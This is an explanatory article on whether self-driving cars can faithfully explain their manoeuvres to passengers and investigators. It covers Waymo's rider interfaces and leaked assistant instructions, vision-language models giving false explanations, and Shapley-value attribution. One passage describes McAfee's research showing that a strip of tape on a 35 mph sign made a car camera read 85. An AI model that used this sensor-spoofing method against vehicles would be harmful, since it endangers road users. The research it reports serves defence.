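# Asking self-driving cars why they acted: explanations for passengers, their limits, and their place in safety assurance and incident investigation

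## Why a self-driving car's unexpected manoeuvre is hard to explain

A self-driving car's software uses data from cameras and other sensors to locate other road users, predict where they may go, and choose a path and speed many times a second. The result usually looks like ordinary driving, but occasionally the car brakes, stops or swerves for a reason that nobody inside can see and its makers cannot readily state. Researchers disagree about what to do. Some want passengers to be able to ask the car why it acted. Others would trust an answer only if it came from the mechanism that made the decision. A third group would rely for safety on evidence about the whole system and on recorded data, regardless of what the car can tell its passengers.

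Take a passenger alone in the back of a robotaxi, on a dry afternoon, on a road that looks clear. The car brakes and stands still. Any of these could have caused it:

- A real hazard that the passenger cannot see or hear. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, builds its cars to recognise police sirens and lights and to pull over for them. A rider wearing headphones may notice neither.
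- A false detection. The software registers an obstacle that is not there, and the result is phantom braking.
- A wrong prediction. The software expects someone on the pavement to step out, and the person stays put.
- A learned habit of the planner, the part of the system that chooses the path and speed. Training can leave a tendency to stop in certain kinds of place, although no engineer ever wrote such a rule.
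- A backup system, working by fixed rules, that overrides the planner.
- A map error, such as a lane closure that ended last week.
- Advice from remote staff, who follow the car over a data link.

From the back seat all of these feel the same.

How a person in the car can respond to an unexpected manoeuvre depends on the car's level of automation. The engineering body SAE grades cars from Level 0, with no driving automation, to Level 5, where the car needs no human in any traffic situation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver must supervise and stay ready to take over. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions but can ask the human to take the wheel, usually within a few seconds. A robotaxi is Level 4, which means it drives without human supervision within set areas and conditions, and its occupants are only passengers. Atakishiyev, Salameh and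 Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, argue that the need for explanations arises mainly from Level 3 upwards, because people there start to rely on the system's own decisions. That threshold may be slightly too high, since a Level 2 driver whose car brakes needlessly must immediately judge whether to override it. A robotaxi passenger does not have to make that judgement and has no realistic way to drive the car.

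### From sensors to brakes

The classic design divides driving into steps, and each step leaves behind something different to read.

Waymo (2020) described how its staff build a detailed three-dimensional map of a place before the cars drive there. Map entries are easy to put into words, such as "the map shows a closed lane here". Such a sentence accurately describes the information the software used even when the map is out of date, so a map error is among the easier causes to find, provided somebody thinks to check the map.

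The next stage is perception, in which neural networks turn raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects. The same Waymo report illustrates the result at a junction in Mountain View, California, with green and purple boxes around vehicles, yellow ones around pedestrians and red ones around cyclists. A program can put a box into words, such as "pedestrian, fourteen metres ahead, on the right". Explaining why the network drew the box is harder, because the network computes it through a very large number of multiplications over pixel values and laser returns, and an engineer usually cannot identify which ones represented "legs" or "walking". A phantom pedestrian has a label, a position and a size in the log, just as a real one does, and its confidence score may or may not be low enough to reveal the error.

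Prediction estimates what each object will do. Waymo says its software treats cars, cyclists and pedestrians as moving in different ways and works out many possible paths for each. In one of its examples (Waymo, 2019), the car anticipates that a cyclist will leave the bike lane to get round a parked trailer. That prediction is easy to put into words, but the reason the network gave this cyclist a 70 per cent chance of moving out, and not 40, exists only as numbers inside the network. In December 2025 the company gave more detail about its architecture, including what *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reported as fast- and slow-thinking AI for predicting other road users. Predictions can also be hard to verify afterwards, however much engineering detail is available. If the car stops for a cyclist who might swerve, and the cyclist rides straight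 on, a passenger looking out of the window has nothing to check the explanation against.

The planner then picks a path and a speed. Many planners do this by giving each candidate path a penalty and choosing the path with the lowest. In an invented example, a person stands at the kerb, and the prediction step gives a 3 per cent chance that the person will step out. The planner assigns a collision a penalty of 100, so the penalty for driving on is 0.03 × 100 = 3. The penalty for stopping is 2 for the discomfort of braking plus 0.5 for the delay, or 2.5 in total, so the car stops. If the chance had been 2 per cent, the penalty for driving on would have been 2, and the car would have kept going.

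An honest explanation of that stop has to mention both the person at the kerb and the weight given to discomfort, because with that weight at 3 the car would have driven past the same person. Someone chose these weights, or a training process set them. *How Driverless Cars Think*, a 2018 letter by two Carnegie Mellon philosophers in *Issues in Science and Technology*, makes the general point that a developer can build a car always to drive as safely as possible or always to obey the law, but cannot fully have both, and that the technology does not determine which should take priority. A passenger who asks why the car stopped may be asking about a decision of that kind, made long before the trip.

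Driving style can also change while the street stays the same. Bindley (2025) wrote in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that Waymo's cars in San Francisco had for years been the most polite drivers on the road, until people there began to find them as assertive as a New York taxi. A regular rider would not find the cause of such a change by looking at the street.

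Control, the last step in the chain, turns the chosen path into steering, acceleration and braking. These are physical quantities and easy to report, but passengers who are told the car is "braking at four metres per second squared" learn only what they have already felt.

Backup systems run alongside this chain. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a fail-safe as the ability to bring the car to a safe stop when its main functions fail and no backup driver is aboard. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, fits its cars with a crash avoidance system. Its *Rider Manual* (2025) warns that when the system activates, the seat belt may pull tight and lock for up to 20 seconds. Backup rules can be very short, for instance "brake if impact is less than two seconds away", and a short rule makes an excellent explanation. But if the backup overrode the planner, an explanation drawn from the planner will describe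 a manoeuvre the car did not make.

Some stops have no named trigger. According to Zoox (2025), its test cars can make a safe stop when they meet an unknown situation. The software has no label for such a situation, so it could truthfully report only that it did not recognise something. Zoox's remote operators can also monitor its test cars, and Waymo's staff watch all of Waymo's active cars. When a car stops because of a remote worker's advice, the reason lies in what that person saw and sent, so even a perfect reading of every network in the car would show the instruction but not the grounds for it.

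### One network for everything, and networks that write

In a step-by-step design, engineers can inspect what each step passes to the next. An end-to-end model has few or no such intermediate outputs, because it is one trained neural network that maps sensor data to a driving path. It may represent a pedestrian only as a pattern spread over thousands of values, with no box or label. Engineers can read the inputs and the path, but the values in between may have no designed meaning. Atakishiyev and colleagues add that separate training runs on the same data can yield different results. A tendency to stop at a certain kind of junction may therefore come from neither the engineers nor the data alone, and two networks with the same documented history may not share it.

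Newer research systems seem to make a car's manoeuvres easier to explain. A reasoning driving model writes out its reasons in words and also produces a driving path. For example, it might write that a cyclist is ahead, the lane is narrow and the car should therefore slow down, and produce a path that slows the car. Engineers call the written steps a chain of thought. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the chipmaker NVIDIA that covers 171 papers, sorts 130 such methods by the form their intermediate steps take. Some use sentences, while others use pictures or maps of the near future, internal number patterns that no person can read, or material fetched from outside the model, such as traffic rules and tool outputs.

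People can read sentences, compare them with the highway code and pass them on to passengers. Their weakness, according to the survey, is their link to the action. A model may describe a scene correctly and still output a poor path. The text may also look like reasoning when a separate planner, or a separate output branch of the network, produced the path, which the survey calls rationalisation. Language also groups things differently from driving. Tang and colleagues point out that "trash bin" and "stalled car" have very different meanings, but the objects are identical as things to steer around. The same words can also describe very different manoeuvres, since "slow down for the cyclist" fits both a gentle lift off the accelerator and an emergency stop.

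Writing out reasoning also takes time, and a car has little of it. One method in the survey, OneVL, replaces the written chain with six internal number patterns. On a standard planning benchmark, it scored 88.84 and took 4.46 seconds, against 88.29 and 6.58 seconds for a version that wrote its reasoning out. This is one method on one test, and the two scores are nearly equal, but a designer who can save a third of the time without making the driving worse has a good reason to drop the written reasoning. The survey describes a whole group of methods that use written reasoning during training and shorten or remove it on the road. The most readable models may therefore be used only during development.

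### Descriptions, reasons and causes

People easily confuse several kinds of answer to "why did you stop?" "The car is stopping" only describes the manoeuvre. "A vehicle is stopped ahead" gives a reason, something that would justify stopping. A cause is whatever actually produced the stop, without which the car would have driven on. A good reason may not be the cause, because the car could be braking for something else even though a vehicle is stopped ahead.

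Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names what actually caused the decision, even if the car was wrong about the road. They call it plausible if a listener finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose a robotaxi stops some way behind a parked delivery van because its perception network has mistaken a life-size figure on a poster for a pedestrian about to cross. "I stopped because of the van" is a plausible explanation, since the passenger can see the van and careful drivers do slow down for vans. It is unfaithful, because the car would have stopped even if the van hadn't been there. "I stopped for a pedestrian on the left" is faithful, but a passenger who looks left and sees only a poster will probably think the car is malfunctioning. An engineer given the faithful explanation would fix the pedestrian detector, while one given the explanation about the van would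 adjust how the car treats parked vans, and the car would stop again at the next such poster.

Passengers cannot tell from the two sentences which explanation is faithful and which only sounds convincing. They may even favour the convincing one, because they judge an explanation against the road they can see, and the faithful one fails that check exactly when the car made a mistake.

A manoeuvre also has a longer chain of causes than one sentence can describe. The car stopped because its network drew a box labelled "pedestrian", the box appeared because the network misclassified a poster, and it did so perhaps because its training data contained few posters. Each of these is a correct answer for somebody. Atakishiyev and colleagues observe that an ordinary passenger may need an explanation in everyday language, while a system engineer wants technical detail. An explanation can legitimately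 leave out most of the chain and still be faithful, provided the causes it mentions are part of that chain.

### What riders meet, and what they hear about it

By January 2026, Waymo alone was providing more than 450,000 paid trips a week without a human driver, the company told California's regulator. *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* (Hively, 2026) reports that riders with Waymo, Zoox and Tesla have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes. These anecdotes cannot show how common such events are among so many trips, but Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* warn riders that they might notice more sudden braking than they are used to. The company attributes this to a cautious and defensive driving style.

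Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reported that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres injured Waymo and Zoox test drivers, who spend whole shifts in the cars, and that some needed months off work. Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, also traced the injuries to hard braking. A manufacturer's diagnosis does not always solve the problem. Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, noted that some of Waymo's problems persisted after a software fix. The engineers may have repaired a plausible cause and missed the real one, though a fix can also fail for more ordinary reasons.

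Waymo once planned to tell passengers why its cars acted as they did. Ryan Powell, then its head of user-experience research and design, described the plan in an interview from about 2019, Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*. The passenger screen showed the car's path in green and used laser points to draw pedestrians and cyclists with their arms and legs moving. Messages in the lower part of the screen explained why the car had stopped, for example that it was waiting for pedestrians to clear. A chime sounded when the car braked suddenly for something the passenger could not see. These messages are close to what our stranded passenger wants, but Powell did not explain how the software chose them. A reader therefore cannot tell whether they gave the actual cause of a stop or only the object in view most likely to have caused it.

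An earlier version of that design drew nearby vehicles from laser points too. They looked half-finished, because the laser reflects only off the sides that face the car, and the team feared that riders would start to doubt the technology. The team replaced them with flat blue rectangles, which are tidier and easier to read but further from the raw data. Putting reassurance ahead of faithfulness to the data may be right for a passenger display, but it makes the screen poor evidence of what the car detected.

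The newest interface emphasises the road less. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) describes three coordinated screens in the purpose-built Ojai vehicle, with key ride information, music and cabin controls. A Calm Mode dims the display and shows very little trip information. The announcement does not mention reasons for manoeuvres. Riders can choose among three levels of spoken announcement, from full narration to minimal, and Waymo promises in *Accessibility features* that any trip update the car speaks aloud will also appear as on-screen text.

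Passengers in Waymo's Ojai vehicles can also talk to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, which adjusts the air conditioning, answers questions about the neighbourhood and passes on requests to pull over. Gemini runs entirely independently of the driving system, according to Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026). It has no access to real-time driving data, so it has no basis for explaining to a rider why the car stopped.

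An earlier version of Waymo's assistant was instructed not to explain the car's actions. In December 2025 the blogger wongmjane published the instructions, found in the code of Waymo's app, in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*, which Dataconomy (2025) also covered. The assistant was never to "speculate on, explain, confirm, deny, or comment on" the car's real-time actions, and was to turn immediately to a general assurance about safe design. It was to comfort nervous riders by saying that the system sees all around the vehicle. Waymo had not yet released the assistant, and the instructions have since changed at least to let it request a pullover, which the old version could not do. Without access to the driving data, the assistant could only have offered fluent, plausible guesses, so refusing to explain was more honest. The general assurance is harder to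 defend, because riders would have received the same one whether the car had stopped correctly or for no reason.

The passenger's remaining option is to call support. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describes a touchscreen that shows trip progress and arrival time and has Support and Pull Over buttons, plus a physical Stop button between the dome lights. If a ride stops unexpectedly, Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* advises passengers to tap Support and stay inside. Zoox asks riders to contact support at once and keep their seat belts on until the car moves off or somebody speaks to them. Waymo's *In-car features* also lists a Support button and a Pull over control. If a Waymo car stops and cannot continue, an agent calls through the car's speakers or the rider's phone, shares "more details" and tells the rider whether the car can carry on by itself. If it cannot, a roadside team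 comes and drives it. For stops that end without help, Waymo gives riders a general explanation in advance: "Sometimes, the car just needs a moment to decide how to proceed."

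## The case for letting passengers ask the car why

A general explanation given in advance does not explain to riders why the car has just stopped. Atakishiyev and colleagues, at the University of Alberta and Huawei's Canadian subsidiary, want the car to give a reason for the particular manoeuvre. Earlier researchers had mostly studied explanations as a way to win public trust, but this group argues that they can also prevent accidents. Their paper was released as a preprint in 2024 and later appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems*. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a briefing drawn from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, Hampson (2025) highlighted the example of a passenger who corrects a car that has misread a speed limit sign.

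A self-driving car acts on how its software interprets the road. People in the car form their own interpretation from what they see out of the window and what they already know, such as that nobody drives past a school at 85 mph. They usually can't compare the two, because the car's movement doesn't reveal how the software interpreted the road. If the car gives its reason, they can. Atakishiyev and colleagues therefore want a display that shows people in the car what the car is responding to, possibly with an emergency button to press if the reason is wrong.

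### The altered speed-limit sign

Their main example comes from a test in which researchers at the security company McAfee tried to fool a car's camera by altering road signs. The researchers began in the laboratory with stop signs and a webcam. They then switched to speed limit signs, because some cars of the time used those, but cars did not yet brake for stop signs by themselves. They targeted a Mobileye camera system that Tesla had installed in its 2016 Model S and Model X.

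McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports that four stickers on a 35 mph sign made the camera read 85. The team then removed stickers to see when the trick would fail. It still worked with a single strip of black electrical tape, about two inches long, that lengthened the middle bar of the 3. Many people who looked at the sign did not realise anyone had altered it.

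A wrong number on a display does no harm by itself, but the team learned from an owners' forum and Tesla's release notes that a feature called Speed Assist could pass the number to the cruise control. When the driver double-tapped the cruise control lever, the car took 85 mph as its target and began to accelerate. McAfee's testers braked well before it reached that speed. The 50 mph in the title of MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) is therefore the difference between the two limits, not speed the car gained in the filmed demonstration.

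Atakishiyev and colleagues point out that an ordinary person in the car would not have known why it sped up, because the tape was so hard to notice. They argue that if the car had displayed "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" as it approached the sign, a passenger or backup driver could have recognised the mistake and slowed the car or pressed an emergency stop. The message would have misstated the speed limit, but it would have given the car's actual reason for accelerating, and almost anyone could have seen that the reason was absurd.

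This was driver assistance, and the driver had just switched on the cruise control and could brake at any moment. Mobileye replied to the research that it had designed the system to assist a human driver, not to support autonomous driving, and that the altered sign could fool people too (Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*). McAfee itself thought a real attack of this kind was improbable. The trick needed a particular sequence of driver actions, and in limited tests it did not work on a 2020 car with Mobileye's newer camera.

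The driver also had part of the explanation already, because the car's display showed the 85. The proposed message would have linked that number to the acceleration. This might help a driver who is watching the instruments a little, and a robotaxi passenger who has no instruments to watch more. However, nobody has tested the message in this case. McAfee studied whether tape could fool a camera, and Atakishiyev and colleagues infer that a message would have led someone to intervene. Whether a passenger could intervene in time is a separate question.

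A less obvious error would also have been harder to catch. In McAfee's laboratory tests, one altered 35 mph sign was read as 45 mph. "The speed limit is 45 mph, accelerating" would sound normal to most passengers, although an extra 10 mph can matter a great deal to a pedestrian. A live explanation is most useful when the car's mistake is large enough for a passenger to recognise without a map or a clear view of the sign.

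Engineers may still find smaller errors later if the car keeps a history of its actions paired with their explanations, as Atakishiyev and colleagues propose. A speed record alone would show only that the car accelerated at a certain place. If the record also contained "speed limit 85", an engineer could compare that with the map and know to check the sign. This comparison would catch a wrong limit of 45 just as well as one of 85, and it would not depend on an alert passenger.

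### Right and wrong actions, right and wrong explanations

Explanations can be wrong too, so Atakishiyev and colleagues distinguish four combinations:

- Right action, right explanation. The car stops at a red light, and the passenger hears that the light is red. This is the goal, although the passenger has no reason to do anything about it.
- Right action, wrong explanation. The car correctly turns right, and the passenger hears a reason for turning left, as happened when the researchers put a trick question to a video model. The turn is safe, but a passenger who notices the error may stop believing the explanations or start to doubt good driving.
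- Wrong action, right explanation. The car drives through a red light, and the explanation reveals the error.
- Wrong action, wrong explanation. The car drives through a red light, and the passenger hears that the light has turned green.

A correct account of a wrong action helps people decide what to do next. A passenger who learns that the car failed to detect a traffic light can end the ride before the next junction, and an engineer learns which part to repair. A car that misses a red light and a car that detects it but proceeds anyway drive through the junction in the same way, so the engineer needs the record to tell the faults apart. If the record shows "no traffic light detected", the fault lies in perception, but if it shows "red light, junction clear, proceeding", perception worked and the planner is at fault.

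Atakishiyev and colleagues' own sample answer is less helpful than that. They suggest that a good system, asked why the car kept going, would reply that the light was red and it seems to have made a mistake. This admits the error without giving its cause. And if any part of the car could tell in time that the light was red, its engineers should have connected that part to the brakes. The answer makes more sense in a record read the next day, because a slower and more accurate model could have produced it after the event.

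Atakishiyev and colleagues call a false account of a wrong action the most undesirable case. Such an account can stop the people who might have caught the error. Suppose a car runs a red light and tells its passenger, "The light turned green." Without any explanation, a passenger who thought the light was red would stay worried and might call support. The false explanation may persuade that passenger to forget about it, especially if they only glimpsed the light. A blind passenger can't check the explanation by looking at the light. A support agent who reads the same explanation may close the complaint, and if the explanation goes into the record, an engineer may never look at the junction.

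How often this happens depends on when the explanations fail as well as how often. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 unexpected manoeuvres, of which 50 are mistakes, and correctly explains 950 of them. If the 50 wrong explanations are spread at random, only two or three would fall on mistakes, and passengers would get a correct explanation of the other 47 or 48. If they all fall on the mistakes, the explanations are still 95 per cent accurate but never help anyone catch a mistake. The second pattern is a real possibility when the explanation and the driving depend on the same camera, because glare or tape that causes errors in one is likely to cause errors in the other.

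The four combinations also leave out whether an explanation is faithful. "The light is green" would be a valuable answer from a car that had misread a red light, because a passenger could see the error and an engineer would know to examine the camera software. The answer in the researchers' test could not help an engineer in this way, because it came from a separate model that was watching a video and had no access to the driving software.

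Atakishiyev and colleagues accept that a convincing but false explanation is worse than none, so they want an explanation system to describe the scene accurately or "fail safely" by giving no explanation. They also want explanations to state the system's confidence, particularly in fog or at night. "Possible pedestrian on the left, low confidence" would be less reassuring than "pedestrian on the left", but it would tell the passenger that a second look is worthwhile.

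### Five uses, and the time each one allows

Atakishiyev and colleagues list five uses for explanations. The first, explaining to control, means giving a driver or passenger a live reason so that they can step in, as in the speed limit example. Explaining to enhance means engineers review explanations to find and correct faulty sensors and software errors. Explaining to defend means using explanations to find weaknesses an attacker could exploit, such as a camera that misreads a taped sign. Explaining to adapt means developers learn how cars on the road respond to rare situations and refine the system over time. Explaining to comply means helping authorities judge whether the car's decisions follow the rules, and so whether to approve it.

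Only control requires anyone in the car to hear the explanation. The other four would work even if the car stored its explanations and never showed them to a passenger. For example, Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss an analysis, intended for developers, of a simulated car that follows another and chooses whether to slow down, keep its speed or accelerate. Three of the car's five inputs had most of the influence: its own forward speed, the gap, and the forward speed of the car in front. They suggest that developers could remove the other two inputs to simplify the model. That may be reasonable for following a car in a straight line, but sideways movement could matter when another car cuts in. An engineer should therefore check which situations the analysis covered before removing any inputs.

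Compliance also includes being able to explain a crash. The roboticist Alan Winfield told Scientific American that after a serious crash it would be unacceptable to tell an investigator or a judge, "We just don't understand why the car did that." Atakishiyev and colleagues raise the same concern with the "Molly problem", an imagined crash without witnesses. However, investigators need an account that stands up to examination, and an explanation written for a passenger may not.

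The uses also differ in how quickly an explanation has to arrive. Atakishiyev and colleagues divide explanations into four time scales:

| Explanation | Time scale | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | Milliseconds | Why the car braked hard for a sudden obstacle |
| Perceptual | Seconds | The car has detected a pedestrian or a stop sign |
| Behavioural | Seconds to minutes | Why the car will take a different route |
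| Post-trip | Minutes to years | A review of the whole journey and its critical moments |

A car can issue a warning within milliseconds, but a passenger needs a second or more to read even a few words. Immediate feedback therefore has to be something like a sound, a light or a vibration, with the reason following once the car has acted. Atakishiyev and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know less about the timing of explanations than about their form and content, and call for tests with people of different abilities.

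By the time a passenger has noticed a manoeuvre, asked about it and heard the answer, an emergency is usually over. To help someone control the car, an explanation has to come unprompted, as with "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating". Asking is more useful when the car is standing still for no visible reason, when it keeps doing something odd, or when a passenger wants to know whether to continue after a fright. The passenger then has time to act on the answer, for instance by ending the ride.

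Unlike a fixed message, a conversation also lets the passenger ask again. Agents Lab's *Cars that Explain* argues for conversation because a good explanation takes account of what the listener believes about the surroundings. If the car says "I stopped for a pedestrian on the left" and the passenger sees only a poster, the passenger could reply that nobody is there. The car could then give the supposed pedestrian's position, and the passenger could report that it matches the poster. A one-line message would have left the passenger confused and the error unreported. Agents Lab also requires all explanations to be faithful, which is harder in a conversation because the car could invent something in each follow-up answer.

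### What a robotaxi company owes its passengers

Another argument is fairness, which would hold even if explanations never prevented a crash. A robotaxi passenger trusts a machine with their physical safety, and the company behind it has decided how to weigh their comfort and time against risk. A passenger in an ordinary taxi can ask why the driver braked and expect an honest answer. On this view, the company should still have a duty to answer when software replaces the driver.

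Iris Howley, a computer scientist at Williams College, told MIT Technology Review that people need the power to disagree with an automated decision or reject it. An explanation from a car informs passengers but doesn't give them that power. They also need a way to act when the reason is bad, such as a button that makes the car pull over or a complaint that somebody will investigate.

The case for explaining routine braking is weaker than the case for explaining why a car has stopped in a live traffic lane, with a passenger alone inside and no driver or conductor to ask. Bus and train passengers are not given a reason each time the vehicle brakes, and few of them feel wronged. For routine braking, perhaps a carrier owes its passengers only a safe vehicle and a proper account when something goes seriously wrong. Blind passengers have a particularly strong claim to explanations, because a sighted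 passenger can often find the reason by looking out of the window. Atakishiyev and colleagues likewise think explanations could especially help people with visual or hearing impairments recognise a malfunction and pause the trip.

If passengers are owed an explanation out of fairness, it also has to be honest. An invented reason might calm a passenger as well as a real one, but it would treat the passenger as someone to soothe rather than someone entitled to an answer. Telling the passenger that the system did not record a reason would be more respectful. The duty to explain may also extend to people outside the car. An earlier survey by Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021) opens with a picture of a vehicle explaining its decision to bystanders. If a robotaxi forces a cyclist off the road, the cyclist has at least as good a claim to an explanation as the passenger, because the cyclist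 never agreed to the ride.

The same survey argues that self-driving cars need to explain their decisions in order to comply with regulations in many jurisdictions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), often cited as the source of a "right to an explanation", provides a narrower right than that phrase suggests. Its preamble mentions an explanation of an automated decision, but a preamble is not binding by itself. Article 22 is binding, and it restricts decisions about a person that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

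Article 15 of the regulation adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that saying how far different data would have changed the result might suffice. European law therefore gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, and the words "actually applied" suggest that the explanation should be faithful, not merely plausible.

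That right probably does not cover a driving manoeuvre. A credit check uses a customer's personal data to make a decision about them. A robotaxi brakes because of what its sensors detect on the road, normally without using the passenger's name, account or payment history. Most stops also have no effect comparable to the refusal of credit. A crash does, but a serious effect is not enough if the software did not use the passenger's data to make a decision about them. A pedestrian might have a slightly better argument, since a camera image of a person can be personal data and the car used it to decide whether to brake, although this would stretch a law written with credit and recruitment in mind.

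Passengers in the EU can still request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which might include trip records, cabin video and calls to support. These could help show what happened during a ride, but the company would not have to explain why the car made a particular stop. A passenger would have a much stronger claim to an explanation if software alone closed their account. The EU's AI Act also gives a right to an explanation, but only for decisions made with certain listed high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, and the list does not include driving a car.

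## How a car can answer a why question after it has acted

After a car has braked, an engineer can ask how far different data would have changed the decision, as the Court of Justice suggested for the credit check. This is one way to produce a post-hoc explanation, which is an account that a separate method or model produces after the decision has been made. Post-hoc explanations suit cars already on the road because nobody has to redesign the driving software and the car drives as well as before. But since the explanation comes from outside the mechanism that made the decision, somebody has to show that it matches that mechanism.

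### Showing the video to a language model

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in pictures and text and produces text. To explain a manoeuvre, software selects frames from the car's camera, converts them into numbers that the network can process alongside words, and adds the passenger's question. The network then builds an answer piece by piece, favouring whatever is likely to come next given the frames, the question and the answer so far. The wording of the question therefore influences the answer. For example, "Why is the car turning left?" makes a reply that begins "The car is turning left to" very likely unless the frames outweigh the question's wording.

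Atakishiyev and colleagues showed how this can go wrong with Video-LLaVA, a model of the time that answers questions about video. They chose six driving clips, each 4 to 12 seconds long. On three clips, they asked ordinary questions about what the car was doing, and the model gave sound answers. It failed on the other three:

- In a scene with no traffic light, a leading question produced an answer about a red light.
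- The researchers asked why a car was turning left when it was turning right. The model replied that the car was turning left to avoid a collision with oncoming traffic.
- A car drove straight through a red light. Asked why, the model said that the light had turned green.

A passenger might ask a misleading question without meaning to. For example, people with visual impairments may be unsure which way the car is turning.

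The researchers picked the clips and questions to find weaknesses, so three failures out of six is not an error rate. Unfamiliar-looking footage may also have contributed to the failures, because all three used simulated footage while all three successes used real recordings. The red-light failure did not depend on a trick question, since it was fair to ask why the car kept going.

A larger test from the same period, *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), gives a better idea of how often such models were wrong. The team collected 28,000 short driving videos with 419,000 annotations. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, answered 59.6 per cent of the test questions truthfully, against 96.6 per cent for people. The team also trained a program to judge whether answers were true, whose scores closely tracked those of human judges.

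These results are dated, and the left-turn question probably wouldn't mislead a current model. But interpreting images more accurately doesn't solve everything. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested five newer language models on written data about driving scenes instead of video, so they had no images to misread. Their explanations still scored only between 2.6 and 3.7 out of 5 for correctness, where 5 meant full agreement with an expert's account of the causes.

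A more basic problem would remain even if the model described every scene perfectly. The robotaxi discussed earlier stopped near a parked van because it had mistaken a poster for a pedestrian. A second robotaxi might stop in the same place because its planner is too cautious around vans. The two videos would be identical, so a model that is given only the video could not explain both stops correctly. It would probably give the van as the reason both times. Such a model will often be right when the car is working properly, because the car then usually brakes for the obvious reason, but it is least reliable when the car has malfunctioned.

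The separation can also be useful. If the second model's output includes a red light that the driving software did not record, an engineer should examine the disagreement. The second model is a good source of additional evidence about the road, but it had no access to how the driving software made its decision.

### Wayve's talking driver

Wayve, a London company that develops end-to-end driving software, brought spoken commentary into industry in September 2023 with its LINGO-1 model. Wayve said the model could comment on driving and answer questions such as "Why did you slow down?" It learned from the company's expert drivers, who described what they were doing as they drove. The Decoder reported that the pictures, speech and driving data came from trips around London. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, told Fortune (2023) that LINGO-1 was about 60 per cent as accurate as a person.

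The drivers' commentary explained their own driving. A model trained on it learns what a London driver would say in a given situation, which may not be why a neural network slowed down there. Wayve also had a more modest aim, to let its staff check how well the model understood a scene. An answer can help with that even if it doesn't give the cause of the car's action. For example, it would be worth knowing that LINGO-1 had overlooked a cyclist in its commentary, whatever the car did.

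*Wayve launches multimodal driving model Lingo-2* (Wood, 2024) described the next version, a single model that uses vision and language both to explain and to determine how the car drives. It was the first model of this kind tested on public roads. The explanation no longer comes from a separate model, but it may still be a rationalisation rather than the real reason the car acted.

Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on LingoQA, continued the research in simulators. In *SimLingo*, they trained a camera-only model to keep its language consistent with its actions. Their driving data included a car regaining control on a bad road surface and turns across oncoming traffic. In September 2026, Wayve and Uber launched supervised rides in London, the first autonomous ride-hailing service in the UK (Wayve, 2026), so Wayve now has passengers who might ask a car why it slowed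 down.

### Dividing the braking among its inputs

Feature attribution examines the driving software directly, measuring how much each input contributed to the output. With camera images, the result is often a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that most influenced the output. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe three ways to make one. Software can calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, alter parts of the picture and measure how the output changes, or fit a much simpler model that imitates the network for inputs close to the one in question. They put SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, in the last group.

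The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised these values in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. In a braking decision, the inputs are the team and the amount of braking is the winnings. Input *i* receives the value

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here n is the number of inputs, and S is any group of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is how hard the car brakes when only the inputs in S are present, so the last bracket is the extra braking that adding i causes. The sum covers every possible group S. The fraction with factorials weights each group by the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

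An invented car with three inputs shows the arithmetic. It can register a pedestrian near the kerb, a wet road and a parked van, and it brakes as follows:

| Inputs present | Braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Wet road | 0 |
| Van | 1 |
| Wet road and van | 1 |
| Pedestrian | 2 |
| Pedestrian and van | 3 |
| Pedestrian and wet road | 4 |
| All three | 5 |

Adding the pedestrian to an empty scene adds 2 units of braking, with a weight of 1/3. Adding the pedestrian to a scene with only the wet road adds 4 units, and to one with only the van adds 2, each with a weight of 1/6. Adding the pedestrian when both are present raises the braking from 1 to 5, an increase of 4 units with a weight of 1/3. The pedestrian's value is therefore 2/3 + 4/6 + 2/6 + 4/3 = 3. The same calculation gives 1 for the wet road and 1 for the van. The three values add up to the 5 units of braking that actually took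 place, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

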